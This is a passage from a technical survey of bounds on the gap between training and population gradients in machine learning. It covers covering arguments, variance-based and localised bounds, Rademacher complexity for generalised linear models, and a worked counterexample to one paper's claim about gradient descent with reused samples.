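The last step fills in the space between centres. Moving a distance ε changes ∇F_S and ∇F by at most Lε each, so it changes the gap by at most 2Lε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the ball then satisfies

‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ t + 2Lε.

With ε = 1/n, the second term is 2L/n and the first is of order τ√(d·log n/n). The factor d appears because the number of centres grows exponentially with d and the bound depends on the logarithm of that number. The factor log n comes from the spacing of the centres.

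In the running example, τ = 1, L = 1, d = 100 and n = 10,000. With r = 10, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the list has about 10⁴²⁵ pairs, each with a chance of about 10⁻⁴²⁷ of breaking the bound. The bound is 0.91, about nine times the true gap of 0.1. Placing the centres a hundred times closer together raises the bound only to 1.08.

The tails have to be light because these probabilities must be so small. If we knew only that the gradients had finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality would bound the chance of a large component at one centre by τ²/(ns²). This bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so summing it over 10⁴²⁵ pairs would give a useless result.

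### The theorem of Mei, Bai and Montanari

The best-known result of this kind is Theorem 1(a) of Mei and colleagues (2017). It makes the following assumptions on a ball of radius r:

- The per-example gradients are sub-Gaussian with parameter τ at every w in the ball.
- The Hessian of the population risk has norm at most H at some point of the ball. The Hessian of the loss on an example z changes by at most J(z) times the distance moved, and J(z) has mean at most J*. Both H and J* may grow like a power of d.
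- The sample size is at least C·d·log d, where C depends on that power and on log(rτ/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap at every w in the ball is then at most

τ·√(C·d·log n/n).

The first assumption gives the tail bound at a single centre and direction. The condition on the Hessian replaces L-smoothness in extending the bound to points between centres. It is weaker than L-smoothness in that no single constant has to work for every example. The proof bounds the expected largest Hessian norm in the ball by H + 2rJ*, then uses Markov's inequality to show that the training gradient is unlikely to change much within a distance ε.

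J* has to be allowed to grow with the dimension d. For example, in binary classification with the squared loss (y − s(⟨w, x⟩))², where s is a sigmoid function, J(z) is of order ‖x‖³, which is of order 1,000 for 100 features of variance 1. A larger J* requires a finer cover, but the spacing enters the bound through a logarithm, so a power of d in J* adds only a multiple of log d. The condition on n ensures that log d is no larger than log n, so the final formula can absorb this term. The same condition matters more in the companion bound for Hessians, which a later section covers.

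A uniform gradient bound also restricts where training can get stuck, because the population gradient is no larger than the bound at any stationary point of F_S in the ball. Sampling therefore can't create a local minimum on a steep part of the population risk the way the sine wave in the first section did.

The constants are large. The proof of Mei and colleagues gives the explicit value

τ·√(144·(d·log(108r(H + 2rJ*)nd/(δτ)) + log(4/δ))/n).

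In the running example, H = 1 and J* = 0, so the bound is about 6, or sixty times the true gap. n would have to be several thousand times larger to bring the bound down to 0.1. The theorem is mainly useful for the rate at which the gap shrinks as n grows.

### Replacing the largest gradient with the average one

Many later analyses assume a bound G on the norm of every per-example gradient in the ball and obtain a gap of order G√(d/n). Here G is a maximum over all examples and all settings, including settings that training never comes near. Lei's Theorem 1 (2025) reduces its influence. Write

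V_S(w) = (1/n)·Σᵢ ‖∇f(w; zᵢ)‖²

for the average squared per-example gradient on the training set. If the losses are L-smooth and G bounds the gradients, then with high probability, and up to constants and logarithms, every w in the ball satisfies

‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ √(V_S(w)·d/n) + G·d/n.

The proof uses the same cover, with ε = 1/n, but a different tail bound at each centre. Bernstein's inequality for vectors states that, with probability at least 1 − p, the average of n independent gradients is within

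√(2V·log(2/p)/n) + 2G·log(2/p)/n

of its mean, where V is the expected squared norm of one gradient. A union bound over (3r/ε)^d centres requires p to be exponentially small in d, so log(2/p) becomes a number of order d·log n. This puts √V in front of √(d/n) and G in front of d/n.

The bound still contains V, a population quantity evaluated at the nearest centre, whereas the theorem uses V_S at w itself. Lei shows that V(w) is at most about 2V_S(w) plus a term of order G²d/n, for all w at once. Under the square root, that extra term adds another G·d/n.

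With G = 10, d = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and with constants and logarithms set to 1, the older bound G√(d/n) is 0.32 everywhere. The new one depends on the model:

| V_S(w) | √(V_S(w)·d/n) | G·d/n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.158 | 0.010 | 0.168 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Training tends to move a model down this table. For nonnegative losses, V_S(w) is at most 2L·F_S(w), so the leading term is at most √(2L·F_S(w)·d/n) and vanishes as the training loss approaches zero. A small training gradient doesn't guarantee a small leading term, because large per-example gradients can cancel in the average. At the training minimum of the running example, the per-example gradients cancel exactly, yet V_S is about 100.

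Another advantage of V_S(w) is that it can be computed from the training data. Lei compares the theorem with a 2017 bound by Zhang, Yang and Jin that uses the excess risk F(w) − F(w*) instead. The excess risk depends on the unknown distribution, and the proof of that bound requires the loss to be convex.

Theorem 2 removes the assumption of bounded gradients. By L-smoothness, no gradient norm in a ball of radius R exceeds LR + b, where b is the largest gradient norm at the origin, so LR + b replaces G. The 2025 theorem for SGD in the previous section uses the resulting uniform bound. With L = 1, b = 0, R = 100 and the same d and n, the part that contains the radius is 0.1, compared with 3.2 for the bound in the 2021 analysis.

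Lei drops the term G·d/n from the theorem for SGD under the PL condition, for simplicity. This is harmless when V_S is well above G²d/n, but for a model that fits its training data almost perfectly, the dropped term is larger than the one kept.

The leading term can also be too large by a factor of √d. In the running example it is √(100 · 100/10,000) = 1, ten times the true gap. This happens because Bernstein's inequality multiplies the gradient's full squared norm, here 100, by a logarithm of order d, although the variance in any single direction is only 1. The sub-Gaussian parameter τ measures one direction at a time, so the bound of Mei and colleagues has the right order in this example despite its constants.

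### Tighter bounds near a minimum

A minimiser w* of the population risk depends only on the distribution, so it is fixed before the sample is drawn. The gap at w* therefore has typical size √(E‖∇f(w*; z)‖²/n) and can be bounded without a cover. Localisation uses this to get a tighter bound for every setting close to w*.

This approach applies the covering argument to how much the gap changes from w* to w. L-smoothness bounds the norm of ∇f(w; z) − ∇f(w*; z) by L‖w − w*‖ on every example, so the noise in this difference is small when w is near w*. The change in the gap is then of order L‖w − w*‖·√(d/n). A bound that depends on the actual distance comes from dividing the ball into shells around w*, each with twice the outer radius of the one inside it, and applying a uniform bound to each shell. Starting from a radius of 1/n, about log₂(nR) shells fill a ball of radius R, so the union bound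 over them adds only a log-log term.

Xu and Zeevi developed this method for gradients. Li, Tang and Liu (2021), in *Improved Learning Rates for Stochastic Optimization*, use it to prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every w and up to constants and log-log terms,

‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ L·max(‖w − w*‖, 1/n)·√((d + log(1/δ))/n) + √(E‖∇f(w*; z)‖²·log(1/δ)/n) + B·log(1/δ)/n.

This assumes that n is at least of order d, and that the gradient at w* has moments no larger than those of a variable with exponential tails of scale B. The number of parameters multiplies only the first term, which is proportional to the distance to the minimum. With L = 1, d = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, that term is 0.032 at distance 1 and 0.0003 at distance 0.01. If the expected squared gradient at w* is 1, the second term is about 0.001, not counting its logarithmic factor.

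The bound may still depend on the dimension through E‖∇f(w*; z)‖². In the running example this expectation is 100, and the second term, including its constants, is 0.35 at δ = 0.01. That is 3.5 times the true gap, whereas the global cover gives a bound nine times the true gap.

Lei's bound is small wherever the model fits its training data closely, even far from w*, while the localised bound is small near w*, even when the data are noisy and the training loss stays high.

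Under the PL condition the term containing d disappears altogether once n is large enough. PL with constant μ implies ‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖/μ, where w* is the minimiser nearest to w. Suppose n is at least a constant times L²d/μ², so that the factor multiplying ‖w − w*‖ in the bound is at most μ/2. The gap is then at most ½‖∇F(w)‖ + g, where g stands for the remaining terms, and the triangle inequality gives

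‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ ‖∇F_S(w)‖ + ½‖∇F(w)‖ + g, hence ‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ 2‖∇F_S(w)‖ + 2g.

For d = 1,000, the condition on n requires about 100,000 examples times the unknown constant when L/μ = 10, and ten million times that constant when L/μ = 100. The proof treats w* as fixed when it bounds the gap there, which is justified if F has a single minimiser. If F has many, the one nearest to the trained model depends on the data, and the proof would need an extra step.

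This changes the conclusion about early stopping. By the same calculation, the gap is at most ‖∇F_S(w)‖ + 2g, so its bound falls as training proceeds, whereas in Lei and Tang's 2021 analysis the bound grows. Li and colleagues conclude that, if both risks satisfy PL and n meets the condition, SGD reaches an excess risk of order F(w*)/n + 1/n², up to logarithms, after about n² steps. If only the population risk satisfies PL, their theorem requires n⁴ steps and bounds the average excess risk over the run. With a million examples, the two step counts are 10¹² and 10²⁴. The rate does not contain d explicitly, but F(w*) = d/2 in the running example, so F(w*)/n = 0.005, which is exactly the average excess risk at the training minimum.

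Li and colleagues ran SGD on four small classification datasets, on handwritten digits with a one-hidden-layer network, and on spam detection with a recurrent network. The test risk kept falling throughout training. They also report that the excess risk fits the predicted rate of log n/n², but this is weaker evidence. They compute only the test risk and treat the unknown minimum F(w*) as a constant, and the shape of the fitted curve depends on that constant's value.

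The method extends to losses defined on pairs of examples, as in ranking, where the model must put two items in the right order. The training risk then averages over n(n − 1) pairs, which are not independent because each example appears in many of them. Li and Liu (2021), in *Learning Rates for Nonconvex Pairwise Learning*, separate out the dependence and obtain a bound of the same form, with the distance to w* multiplying √(d/n). In the earlier uniform bound for pairs, that factor was LR + b. The rate still depends on the number of examples n, even though 10,000 examples form about a hundred million pairs.

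### Is the factor √d necessary?

Lei's Proposition 6 gives a lower bound on the largest gap in a ball. Each example x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the loss is

f(w; x) = σ(w₁x) + … + σ(w_{d−1}x) − σ(w_d x), with σ(t) = ½·max(t, 0)².

The loss is smooth, and the minus sign on the last term makes it nonconvex. Its gradient is easy to compute at w = (1, …, 1, 0). An example x = +1 has gradient (1, …, 1, 0), and an example x = −1 has gradient zero. If p is the share of +1s in the training set, the training gradient is (p, …, p, 0) and the population gradient is (½, …, ½, 0). The gap therefore has norm

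√(d − 1)·|p − ½|.

The example works because all d − 1 coordinates contain the same sampling error, the imbalance in n coin tosses, and the errors add up in the norm instead of averaging out. The mean of |p − ½| is at least 1/(2√(2n)), and a concentration inequality shows that |p − ½| exceeds half that value with probability at least 1 − e^(−1/16). In a ball of radius √(d − 1), which contains this w, the largest gap is then at least

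√(d − 1)/(4√(2n)).

With d = 10,001 and n = 1,000,000, this is about 0.018. The proof guarantees a probability of only about 6% because it uses a loose inequality. By the normal approximation, the actual probability is about 72%, and the typical gap at this w is about 0.05.

Lei describes this as matching the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. Both bounds grow like √(d/n) if V_S is held constant, but at this w, V_S is about (d − 1)/2 = 5,000. The upper bound's leading term √(V_S·d/n) is therefore about 7, roughly 140 times the typical gap. Within a fixed ball, the gap in this example doesn't grow with d. It is exactly ‖w‖·|p − ½| at every w, so the dimension enters only through the radius √(d − 1). In a ball of radius 1, the largest gap is about 0.0005 for every d.

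A more general lower bound in the supplement to Lei's paper identifies what does matter. Let N(ε) be the number of functions needed to approximate, to within ε on the training examples, every component of every centred per-example gradient in the ball. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected largest gap is of the order of the expected value of

(1/√n)·sup_ε ε·√(log N(ε)).

For the coin-toss loss, N(ε) is small because every gradient depends on the same coin. The factor √d appears when N(ε) is exponential in d at a constant ε, which means that the gradients in different parts of the ball behave like separate random quantities.

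A loss with this property is easy to construct. By a volume argument, a ball of radius 1 contains at least 2^d points that are at least ½ apart. The loss has a smooth bump of radius ¼ at each point, so no two bumps overlap, and a separate fair coin toss decides whether each bump is on or off for each example. The loss's smoothness constant does not depend on d, and no per-example gradient exceeds the steepest slope g of a bump. With a million examples, the gap at a fixed point of slope g is typically about 0.0005g. For d = 10,001, the largest gap among the 2^10,001 bumps is about 0.059g, or 0.59g·√(d/n). The radius and the gradient bound are fixed here, so the factor √d comes entirely from the number of places where the training gradient can deviate from the population gradient.

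Each example in this construction must contain 2^d independent coin tosses, far more information than real data hold. In a generalised linear model, by contrast, the loss depends on w only through inner products with the inputs. A sampling error in one part of the ball therefore largely determines the errors elsewhere, and bounds for such models can be independent of d.

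## Bounds that do not count parameters

The number of points in a cover grows with every parameter, even those that barely affect the model's predictions. For generalised linear models, Foster and colleagues replaced d in the bound with the sizes of the weights and inputs. Their bounds hold even when d is much larger than n, or infinite.

### Random signs instead of a cover

Toss a fair coin for each training example and let εᵢ be +1 or −1 accordingly. The Rademacher complexity of the gradients over a region W of parameter settings is

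Rad(W) = E_ε sup_w ‖ε₁∇f(w; z₁) + … + εₙ∇f(w; zₙ)‖.

This is the expected length of the signed sum when we choose w, after seeing the signs, to make the sum as long as possible. The signs are random, so a long sum means W is rich enough to fit noise. If W contains a single setting, the signed gradients mostly cancel and the length grows like √n. If W contains a matching w for every pattern of signs, the length can grow like n.

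An argument called symmetrisation shows that this quantity bounds the gradient gap:

1. Draw a second training set S′ of n fresh examples. The population gradient is the average of ∇F_S′(w) over all such sets. The largest value of an average is at most the average of the largest values, so the expected largest gap is at most E sup_w ‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F_S′(w)‖.
2. Swapping the i-th example of S with the i-th example of S′ flips the sign of the i-th difference but leaves the distribution unchanged. We can therefore multiply each difference by εᵢ without changing the expectation.
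3. The triangle inequality separates the two sets, and each contributes E Rad(W)/n.

Together these steps give

E sup_w ‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ (2/n)·E Rad(W).

Foster and colleagues also prove a version that uses only the training set at hand, with a factor of 4 instead of 2 and an extra term of order log(1/δ)/n.

In the running example, when w is in the ball of radius 10 around μ, the signed sum splits into (Σεᵢ)(w − μ) and −Σεᵢ(zᵢ − μ). With n = 10,000, the first part has an average length of up to 800 and the second of about 1,000, so the bound is 2 · 1,800/10,000 = 0.36. The true gap is 0.1, and the bound from the cover was 0.91. The new bound still depends on the dimension d, but only because ‖zᵢ − μ‖² is about d.

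### A chain rule for gradients

To compute Rad(W) for a particular model, Foster and colleagues prove a counterpart to the chain rule of calculus. Suppose the loss on example i is Gᵢ(hᵢ(w)), where the inner function hᵢ returns one number. Its gradient is the outer slope Gᵢ′(hᵢ(w)) times the inner gradient ∇hᵢ(w). If the outer slope is at most a in absolute value and the inner gradient has norm at most b, then

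Rad(W) ≤ 2b·E sup_w Σᵢ εᵢGᵢ′(hᵢ(w)) + 2a·E sup_w ‖Σᵢ εᵢ∇hᵢ(w)‖.

The first term measures how well the outer slopes can match the signs, and the second measures how well the inner gradients can. The full theorem allows hᵢ to return several numbers, with a separate sign for each.

The proof rewrites the norm as the largest inner product with a unit vector v, which turns the i-th term into the product of Gᵢ′(hᵢ(w)) and ⟨∇hᵢ(w), v⟩. Because these factors are bounded in absolute value by a and b respectively, the product changes by at most b times the change in the first factor plus a times the change in the second. The proof then separates the factors with a contraction inequality, under which applying a function of slope at most 1 to a set of numbers cannot make them match random signs much better.

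For a generalised linear model with squared loss, the loss is (s(⟨w, x⟩) − y)², where s is a sigmoid function and the label y is 0 or 1. Suppose that ‖w‖ ≤ B and ‖x‖ ≤ R, where R now bounds the inputs instead of the region of weights.

1. The outer function is Gᵢ(t) = (s(t) − yᵢ)² and the inner function is hᵢ(w) = ⟨w, xᵢ⟩. The inner gradient is the input xᵢ, which does not depend on w.
2. The second term of the chain rule therefore needs no supremum. The signs are independent, so the cross terms in E‖Σεᵢxᵢ‖² vanish and E‖Σεᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ R√n, whatever the dimension.
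3. For the first term, let a₂ be the largest slope of Gᵢ′. Contraction removes Gᵢ′ at the cost of a factor a₂ and leaves E sup_w ⟨w, Σεᵢxᵢ⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most B·E‖Σεᵢxᵢ‖, so the term is at most a₂BR√n.
4. Adding the terms and applying symmetrisation gives

E sup_w ‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ 4(a₂BR² + aR)/√n.

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. For the logistic curve, a is about 0.3 and a₂ about 0.16, so with B = R = 1 and a million examples, the largest expected gap is at most 0.0018.

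The bound does depend on d if the norm of the inputs grows with d. An input with d independent features of variance 1 has norm about √d, so the term BR²/√n becomes Bd/√n. Foster and colleagues find that the covering bound of Mei and colleagues has the same order in this case, d/√n, but they set the sub-Gaussian parameter τ to √d. For standard normal inputs τ is 1, and the covering bound is then of order √(d/n), which is smaller by a factor of √d. With d = 1,000, n = 1,000,000 and constants set to 1, the covering bound is 0.03 and the norm-based bound is 1. The norm-based bound is better when the inputs have a fixed length, as they do after normalisation, or when most of their variation lies in a few directions.

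### From the gap to the excess risk

To turn a small gradient into a low risk, Foster and colleagues prove gradient domination for the same model. Besides assuming that w* gives the true conditional mean of the label, they require the slope of s to stay between c > 0 and C on the interval from −BR to BR. The excess risk is then the mean squared difference between the predictions at w and at w*, and

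F(w) − F(w*) ≤ (C/2c)·⟨∇F(w), w − w*⟩.

This holds because s is increasing. On every input, s(⟨w, x⟩) − s(⟨w*, x⟩) has the same sign as ⟨w − w*, x⟩, so the contributions to the inner product cannot cancel.

Since ‖w − w*‖ is at most 2B, the inequality gives gradient domination with α = 1 and constant BC/c. For α = 2, the proof bounds ‖w − w*‖ in terms of the gradient, which requires the inputs to vary in every relevant direction. The constant becomes C/(4c³λ_min), where λ_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ].

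Theorem 3 combines these conditions with the bound on the gap. It covers the output ŵ of any algorithm that stays in the region, and holds with high probability. Up to constants that depend on B, R, C, c and the failure probability, the excess risk is at most:

| Case | Conditions | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional | ‖x‖ ≤ R, ‖w‖ ≤ B | ‖∇F_S(ŵ)‖ + 1/√n |
| Low-dimensional | the same | (‖∇F_S(ŵ)‖² + 1/n)/λ_min |
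| Sparse | each feature at most R, absolute weights sum to at most B, w* has k nonzero weights | (k/ψ)·(‖∇F_S(ŵ)‖² + log d/n) |

In the sparse case, the norm of the gradient is its largest coordinate, and the absolute weights of w* must sum to exactly B. The constant ψ is a version of λ_min that takes the minimum only over directions with at least half of their total absolute weight on the k coordinates where w* is nonzero. With a million features, a million examples, k = 20, and ψ and the other constants equal to 1, the statistical part of the sparse bound is about 0.0003.

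If inputs have norm at most 1, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix sum to at most 1, so if the inputs vary in all d directions, λ_min is at most 1/d. When λ_min = 1/d, the best case, the low-dimensional bound is of order d/n. Reaching an excess risk of ε therefore takes about min(1/ε², d/ε) examples, which is optimal up to constants. The two counts are equal at ε = 1/d. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the high-dimensional bound requires 10,000 examples and the low-dimensional bound 100,000. For ε = 0.0001, the high-dimensional bound requires 100 million and the low-dimensional bound 10 million.

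Any optimiser can supply ŵ if it reduces the training gradient to order 1/√n within the region. Such a point exists because w* has a training gradient of that order. An ordinary optimiser may leave the region, so Foster and colleagues also analyse training with a penalty proportional to ‖w‖². With a penalty coefficient of order 1/√n, up to a log-log factor, every stationary point of the penalised training risk has excess risk of the same order. The same three bounds hold for robust regression, including losses such as Tukey's biweight, which levels off for large errors.

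The constants can be very large, however. The logistic curve is nearly flat far from zero, and its slope at BR is about e^(−BR). The factor 1/c in the high-dimensional bound is therefore about e^(BR), and the factor 1/c³ in the low-dimensional one about e^(3BR):

| BR | 1/c | 1/c³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 130 |
| 5 | 150 | 3.4 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 10¹³ |

A logistic model needs BR of at least 4.6 to assign a probability of 99% to even one example. The high-dimensional constant also contains (BR)². At BR = 10, with the remaining factors set to 1, the bound drops below 1 only after about five trillion examples. Until then it is uninformative, because the excess risk for this loss cannot exceed 1. Foster and colleagues suggest treating BR as a constant.

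The gap bound does not contain c. The exponential factor comes entirely from gradient domination, which must cover any w at which the curve is flat on the inputs that matter. An older specialised algorithm for this problem, GLMtron, reaches 1/ε² without a lower bound on the slope. Foster and colleagues leave open whether their analysis can do the same. The contraction step also needs Gᵢ′ to change gradually, so it fails for a single ReLU unit, whose slope jumps.

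### When the data vary in a few directions

The norm-based bound treats inputs of norm R as if they could vary equally in all directions. Real inputs usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Lei uses this to sharpen the bound for losses of the form ℓ(y, ⟨w, φ(x)⟩), where φ is a fixed map from inputs to features, possibly infinitely many. Suppose ‖φ(x)‖ ≤ R and ‖w‖ ≤ B, and let M be the smoothness constant of ℓ in its second argument. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ], which measure how much the features vary in each direction. Write r(w) for the mean squared output E⟨w, φ(x)⟩², or 1/n if that is larger. Theorem 3 of Lei's 2025 paper states that, up to constants and logarithms, every w in the ball satisfies

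‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ MR²B/n + MR·√((1 + Σⱼ min(r(w), B²λⱼ))/n).

Lei writes the sum equivalently as the minimum over h of h·r(w) + B²(λ_{h+1} + λ_{h+2} + …). Each of the first h directions contributes r(w), and the rest together contribute B² times their total variance.

The minimum inside the sum comes from two limits on the weights. In the j-th direction, the sampling noise in the average feature has variance of order λⱼ/n, and its effect on the outputs is proportional to the weight wⱼ. That weight cannot exceed B, and it cannot exceed √(r/λⱼ) without pushing the mean squared output above r. The squared effect of the noise is therefore at most of order B²λⱼ/n or r/n, whichever is smaller. A direction in which the data hardly vary contributes almost nothing, even though it has its own parameter.

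If we ignore the limit r, the sum is at most B²R² and the result has the same order as Foster and colleagues' bound, MBR²/√n. The table compares this with Lei's bound for M = R = r = 1 and a million examples, with constants and logarithms set to 1. In both cases the eigenvalues sum to 1.

| B | Norms only | λⱼ proportional to 1/j² | λⱼ = 2^(−j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0040 | 0.0029 |
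| 100 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.040 | 0.0057 |

More generally, Theorem 5 shows that if λⱼ is at most a constant times j^(−p) with p > 1, the main term grows like B^(1/p) instead of B. With p = 2, a ball a hundred times larger makes the bound ten times larger, as in the middle column.

This helps most in long runs of SGD with step sizes 1/√t, where the theory allows B² to grow like √T. If r(w) stays bounded along the path, balancing this growth against the optimisation error 1/√T gives a stopping time of order n^(2p/(p+1)) and a squared population gradient of order n^(−p/(p+1)). With a million examples, the norm-based bound on the squared population gradient is of order 0.001 after a million steps, while Lei's bound with p = 2 is of order 0.0001 after a hundred million steps.

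Kernel methods, which compare inputs through a similarity function, fit this form with infinitely many features. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), on a bounded set of inputs fall faster than any power of j, so p can be as large as we like. But the constant in front of j^(−p) may grow with p and with the input dimension, so we cannot tell from p alone how many examples we need before the fast decay takes effect.

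Lei lists shallow neural networks among the models that the theorem covers. The theorem requires a fixed map φ, so it applies only to networks where only the last layer is trained. Training the hidden layers as well would make the features change with w.

Eigenvalue decay also gives bounds for deep networks, by a different argument. If the hidden layers are wide enough, the network's predictions during training stay close to those of a kernel method. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to bound the excess risk of deep networks with smooth activation functions, without bounding the gradient gap. The rate is n^(−2r/(2r+γ)) up to logarithms, which is the best possible for the kernel problem. Here r measures how well the kernel's main directions represent the target function, and γ measures how quickly the effective number of directions grows.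 For r = γ = ½ the rate is n^(−2/3), or 0.0001 for a million examples. Gradient descent needs about n^(5/3) gradient evaluations to reach this rate, and SGD needs about n^(4/3). The width must grow like a power of n, so the result covers networks with far more parameters than examples, but only where they behave like a model with fixed features.

### The width of the set of gradients

A bound that covers trained hidden layers has to measure how the gradients themselves vary with w. Banerjee, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Loss Gradient Gaussian Width based Generalization and Optimization Guarantees*, do this with a Gaussian width, the average extent of a set in a random direction. For each w, stack the n per-example gradients into one long vector of nd coordinates and divide it by √n. Call the result v(w). The Loss Gradient Gaussian Width of a region W is

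ω(W) = E_g sup_w ⟨v(w), g⟩,

where g is a vector of nd independent standard normal variables. Their Theorem 1 states that Rad(W)/n is at most a constant times ω(W)/√n, so a region with a small width has a small gradient gap.

The stacking is essential to the proof. In the first version of their paper, from 2024, Banerjee and colleagues defined the width using the average gradient, which has only d coordinates. In the proof, they treated the distance between two average gradients as equal to the root-mean-square distance between the per-example gradients. The averages can be much closer than that, because differences on separate examples can cancel. The distance between stacked gradients does equal the root-mean-square distance, but stacking increases the width.

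The proof also assumes that at some setting w₀ in the region every per-example gradient is zero. Without such a setting the inequality can fail. For example, a region that contains a single setting has width zero, because ⟨v(w), g⟩ has mean zero, but its Rademacher complexity is positive. Banerjee and colleagues remark that a more general result can avoid this assumption. Adding the root-mean-square gradient norm at any one setting to ω(W) fixes the inequality, and when gradients are bounded this adds only a term of order 1/√n to the bound.

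For a generalised linear model, a Gaussian version of the contraction argument shows that ω(W) is of order BR², so the width recovers the bound of Foster and colleagues. It does worse in the running example, where the width over the ball of radius 10 around μ is about 10√d = 100 and ω/√n is 1.0, compared with a Rademacher average of 0.18. This is because ω(W) uses a vector of d random numbers for each example, whereas Rad(W) uses a single random sign. Moving w shifts every per-example gradient by the same vector, which can line up with the sum of the random vectors. The width therefore grows with the number of parameters when the gradients can move freely in all d directions.

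#### The claim about reused samples

Theorem 2 of the same paper concerns gradient descent that reuses the same n examples at every step. It states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the gap at every one of T steps is at most

(c·max(ω₀, log d) + √(log T + log(1/δ)))/√n,

where ω₀ is the width of the set of possible starting points only. If the starting point is fixed, ω₀ drops out. This would be remarkable, because nothing in the bound depends on where training goes. A small example shows that the theorem cannot hold as stated.

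Let each example be a whole number j, drawn uniformly from 1 to 100n. The model has one shared parameter a and one parameter bⱼ for every possible example, all starting at zero. The loss is

f(w; j) = ½(1 − bⱼ)² + ½(a − bⱼ)².

This loss is convex and smooth, and its gradients are bounded while the parameters stay between 0 and 1, as they do under gradient descent with a small step size. Training raises bⱼ towards 1 for the examples in the training set and leaves every other bⱼ at zero. The parameter a follows the average of the bⱼ over the training set. After 50n steps with η = 0.1, a is about 0.99 and the training slope with respect to a is almost zero. On a new example, bⱼ is zero at least 99% of the time, so the population slope is about 0.98. The gap is therefore about 0.98 for every n. With c = 1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem's bound is 0.023 for a million examples, and it shrinks as n grows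 for any constant c.

Theorem 3, which derives a small population gradient from Theorem 2, fails on the same example. Banerjee and colleagues write that their proof does not use the form of gradient descent and works for any rule that computes the next parameters from the earlier ones. But gradient descent also uses the training data in each update. A rule that does so could move directly to the parameters with the largest gap, so a bound for all such rules would have to hold uniformly over all the parameters they can reach.

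Theorem 1 correctly gives a constant bound here if we apply it to the whole region that training can reach. With all parameters between 0 and 1, every training example has its own bⱼ to match the random numbers, so the width is about 0.9√n. The width can support a guarantee only for a region chosen before seeing the data. The 2024 version suggests using the parameters that training visits in its last 10% of epochs, but those depend on the training set.

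#### The reduction to last-layer features

Banerjee and colleagues then bound the width for deep networks. Theorem 4 considers a feedforward network with k layers of m units each, and weight matrices within a distance ρ, in operator norm, of their random initial values. Let A be the set of vectors that the last hidden layer can produce for one input as the weights vary, and let ρ₁ be the distance that the output weights may move. With high probability over the initial weights, the width of the gradients on that one input is at most

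c₁·ω(A) + c₂·k(1 + ρ₁)β^(k−1), with β = σ₁ + ρ/√m,

where σ₁ sets the scale of the initial weights. The gradient has about km² coordinates, but the features have only m. For k = 10, m = 1,000 and β = 1, this reduces the largest possible width for gradients of bounded norm from about 3,000 to about 30, plus the second term. The paper proves a similar bound for residual networks.

The theorem covers the gradients on one example, but the gap bound depends on the stacked gradients of all n. If the width for each example is at most ω₁, the stacked width is at most √n·ω₁, because the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. Dividing by √n leaves a bound of order ω₁ on the gap, which does not shrink with more data. The example above reaches this extreme. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the stacked width can range from order 1 to order √n, depending on how similarly the gradients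 on different examples vary with w. A useful bound for a deep network would need a proof that they vary similarly, which Theorem 4 does not provide.

The paper also remarks that for β below 1, enough depth brings the single-example width down to order 1. The width is small because the network then hardly responds to its input. The features have norm at most β^k, and the argument takes k large enough that β^k√m is of order 1. With m = 1,000, the features have norm at most about 0.03, and so does the network's output if the output weights have norm 1.

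#### What the experiments measured

To test gradient domination, Banerjee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a feedforward network on CIFAR-10, and a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, five times each, and computed the ratio of the loss to ‖∇F‖^α. For α = 1, the ratio stayed below 5 in all three models. For α = 2, the PL condition, it stayed below 1 for some models but exceeded 100 for the ResNet-18. These results favour the α = 1 condition for such networks, though a training run can only test the condition at the parameter values it visits.

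The second set sorted the coordinates of the gradient by size over 100 epochs of SGD, for a CIFAR-10 network with about 1,055,000 parameters and an MNIST network with about 120,000. Only a small share of the coordinates were large. The set of gradients with norm 1 and at most 1,000 nonzero coordinates out of 1,055,000 has a width of order 80, compared with about 1,000 for all gradients of norm 1. This comparison is also for one gradient vector per setting, not the stacked vector.

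The third set of experiments measured the features of the last hidden layer in the final 10% of epochs, and found that few were active and that the sum of their absolute values was small. Banerjee and colleagues take this as a sign of a small width. But the width depends on how much the features change as w moves through the region, and even if few features are active at each w, different ones can be active at different values of w. None of the three sets of experiments computes the width of the stacked gradients or compares it with a measured gradient gap.

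## Losses that are not smooth, such as ReLU networks

Most of the bounds so far assume that the gradient changes gradually with the parameters. Many neural networks break this assumption because their units apply the rectified linear function (ReLU), max(t, 0), whose slope is 0 for negative t and 1 for positive t. When a small change in the weights moves a unit's input across zero on some training example, that example's gradient jumps.

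### The gradient as a switch

Foster and colleagues study the simplest case, a single ReLU with the classical perceptron loss, f(w; x, y) = max(−y⟨w, x⟩, 0), where the label y is +1 or −1. The gradient is −yx if y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ 0 and zero otherwise. The weights therefore determine only which of these two values an example's gradient takes, as in a binary classifier.

The last step of the covering argument uses L-smoothness to extend a bound from each centre to the points around it. This step fails for a ReLU because no finite L works. However close w is to a centre, an example may activate the ReLU at one and not at the other, and its gradient then differs by ‖x‖ between the two.

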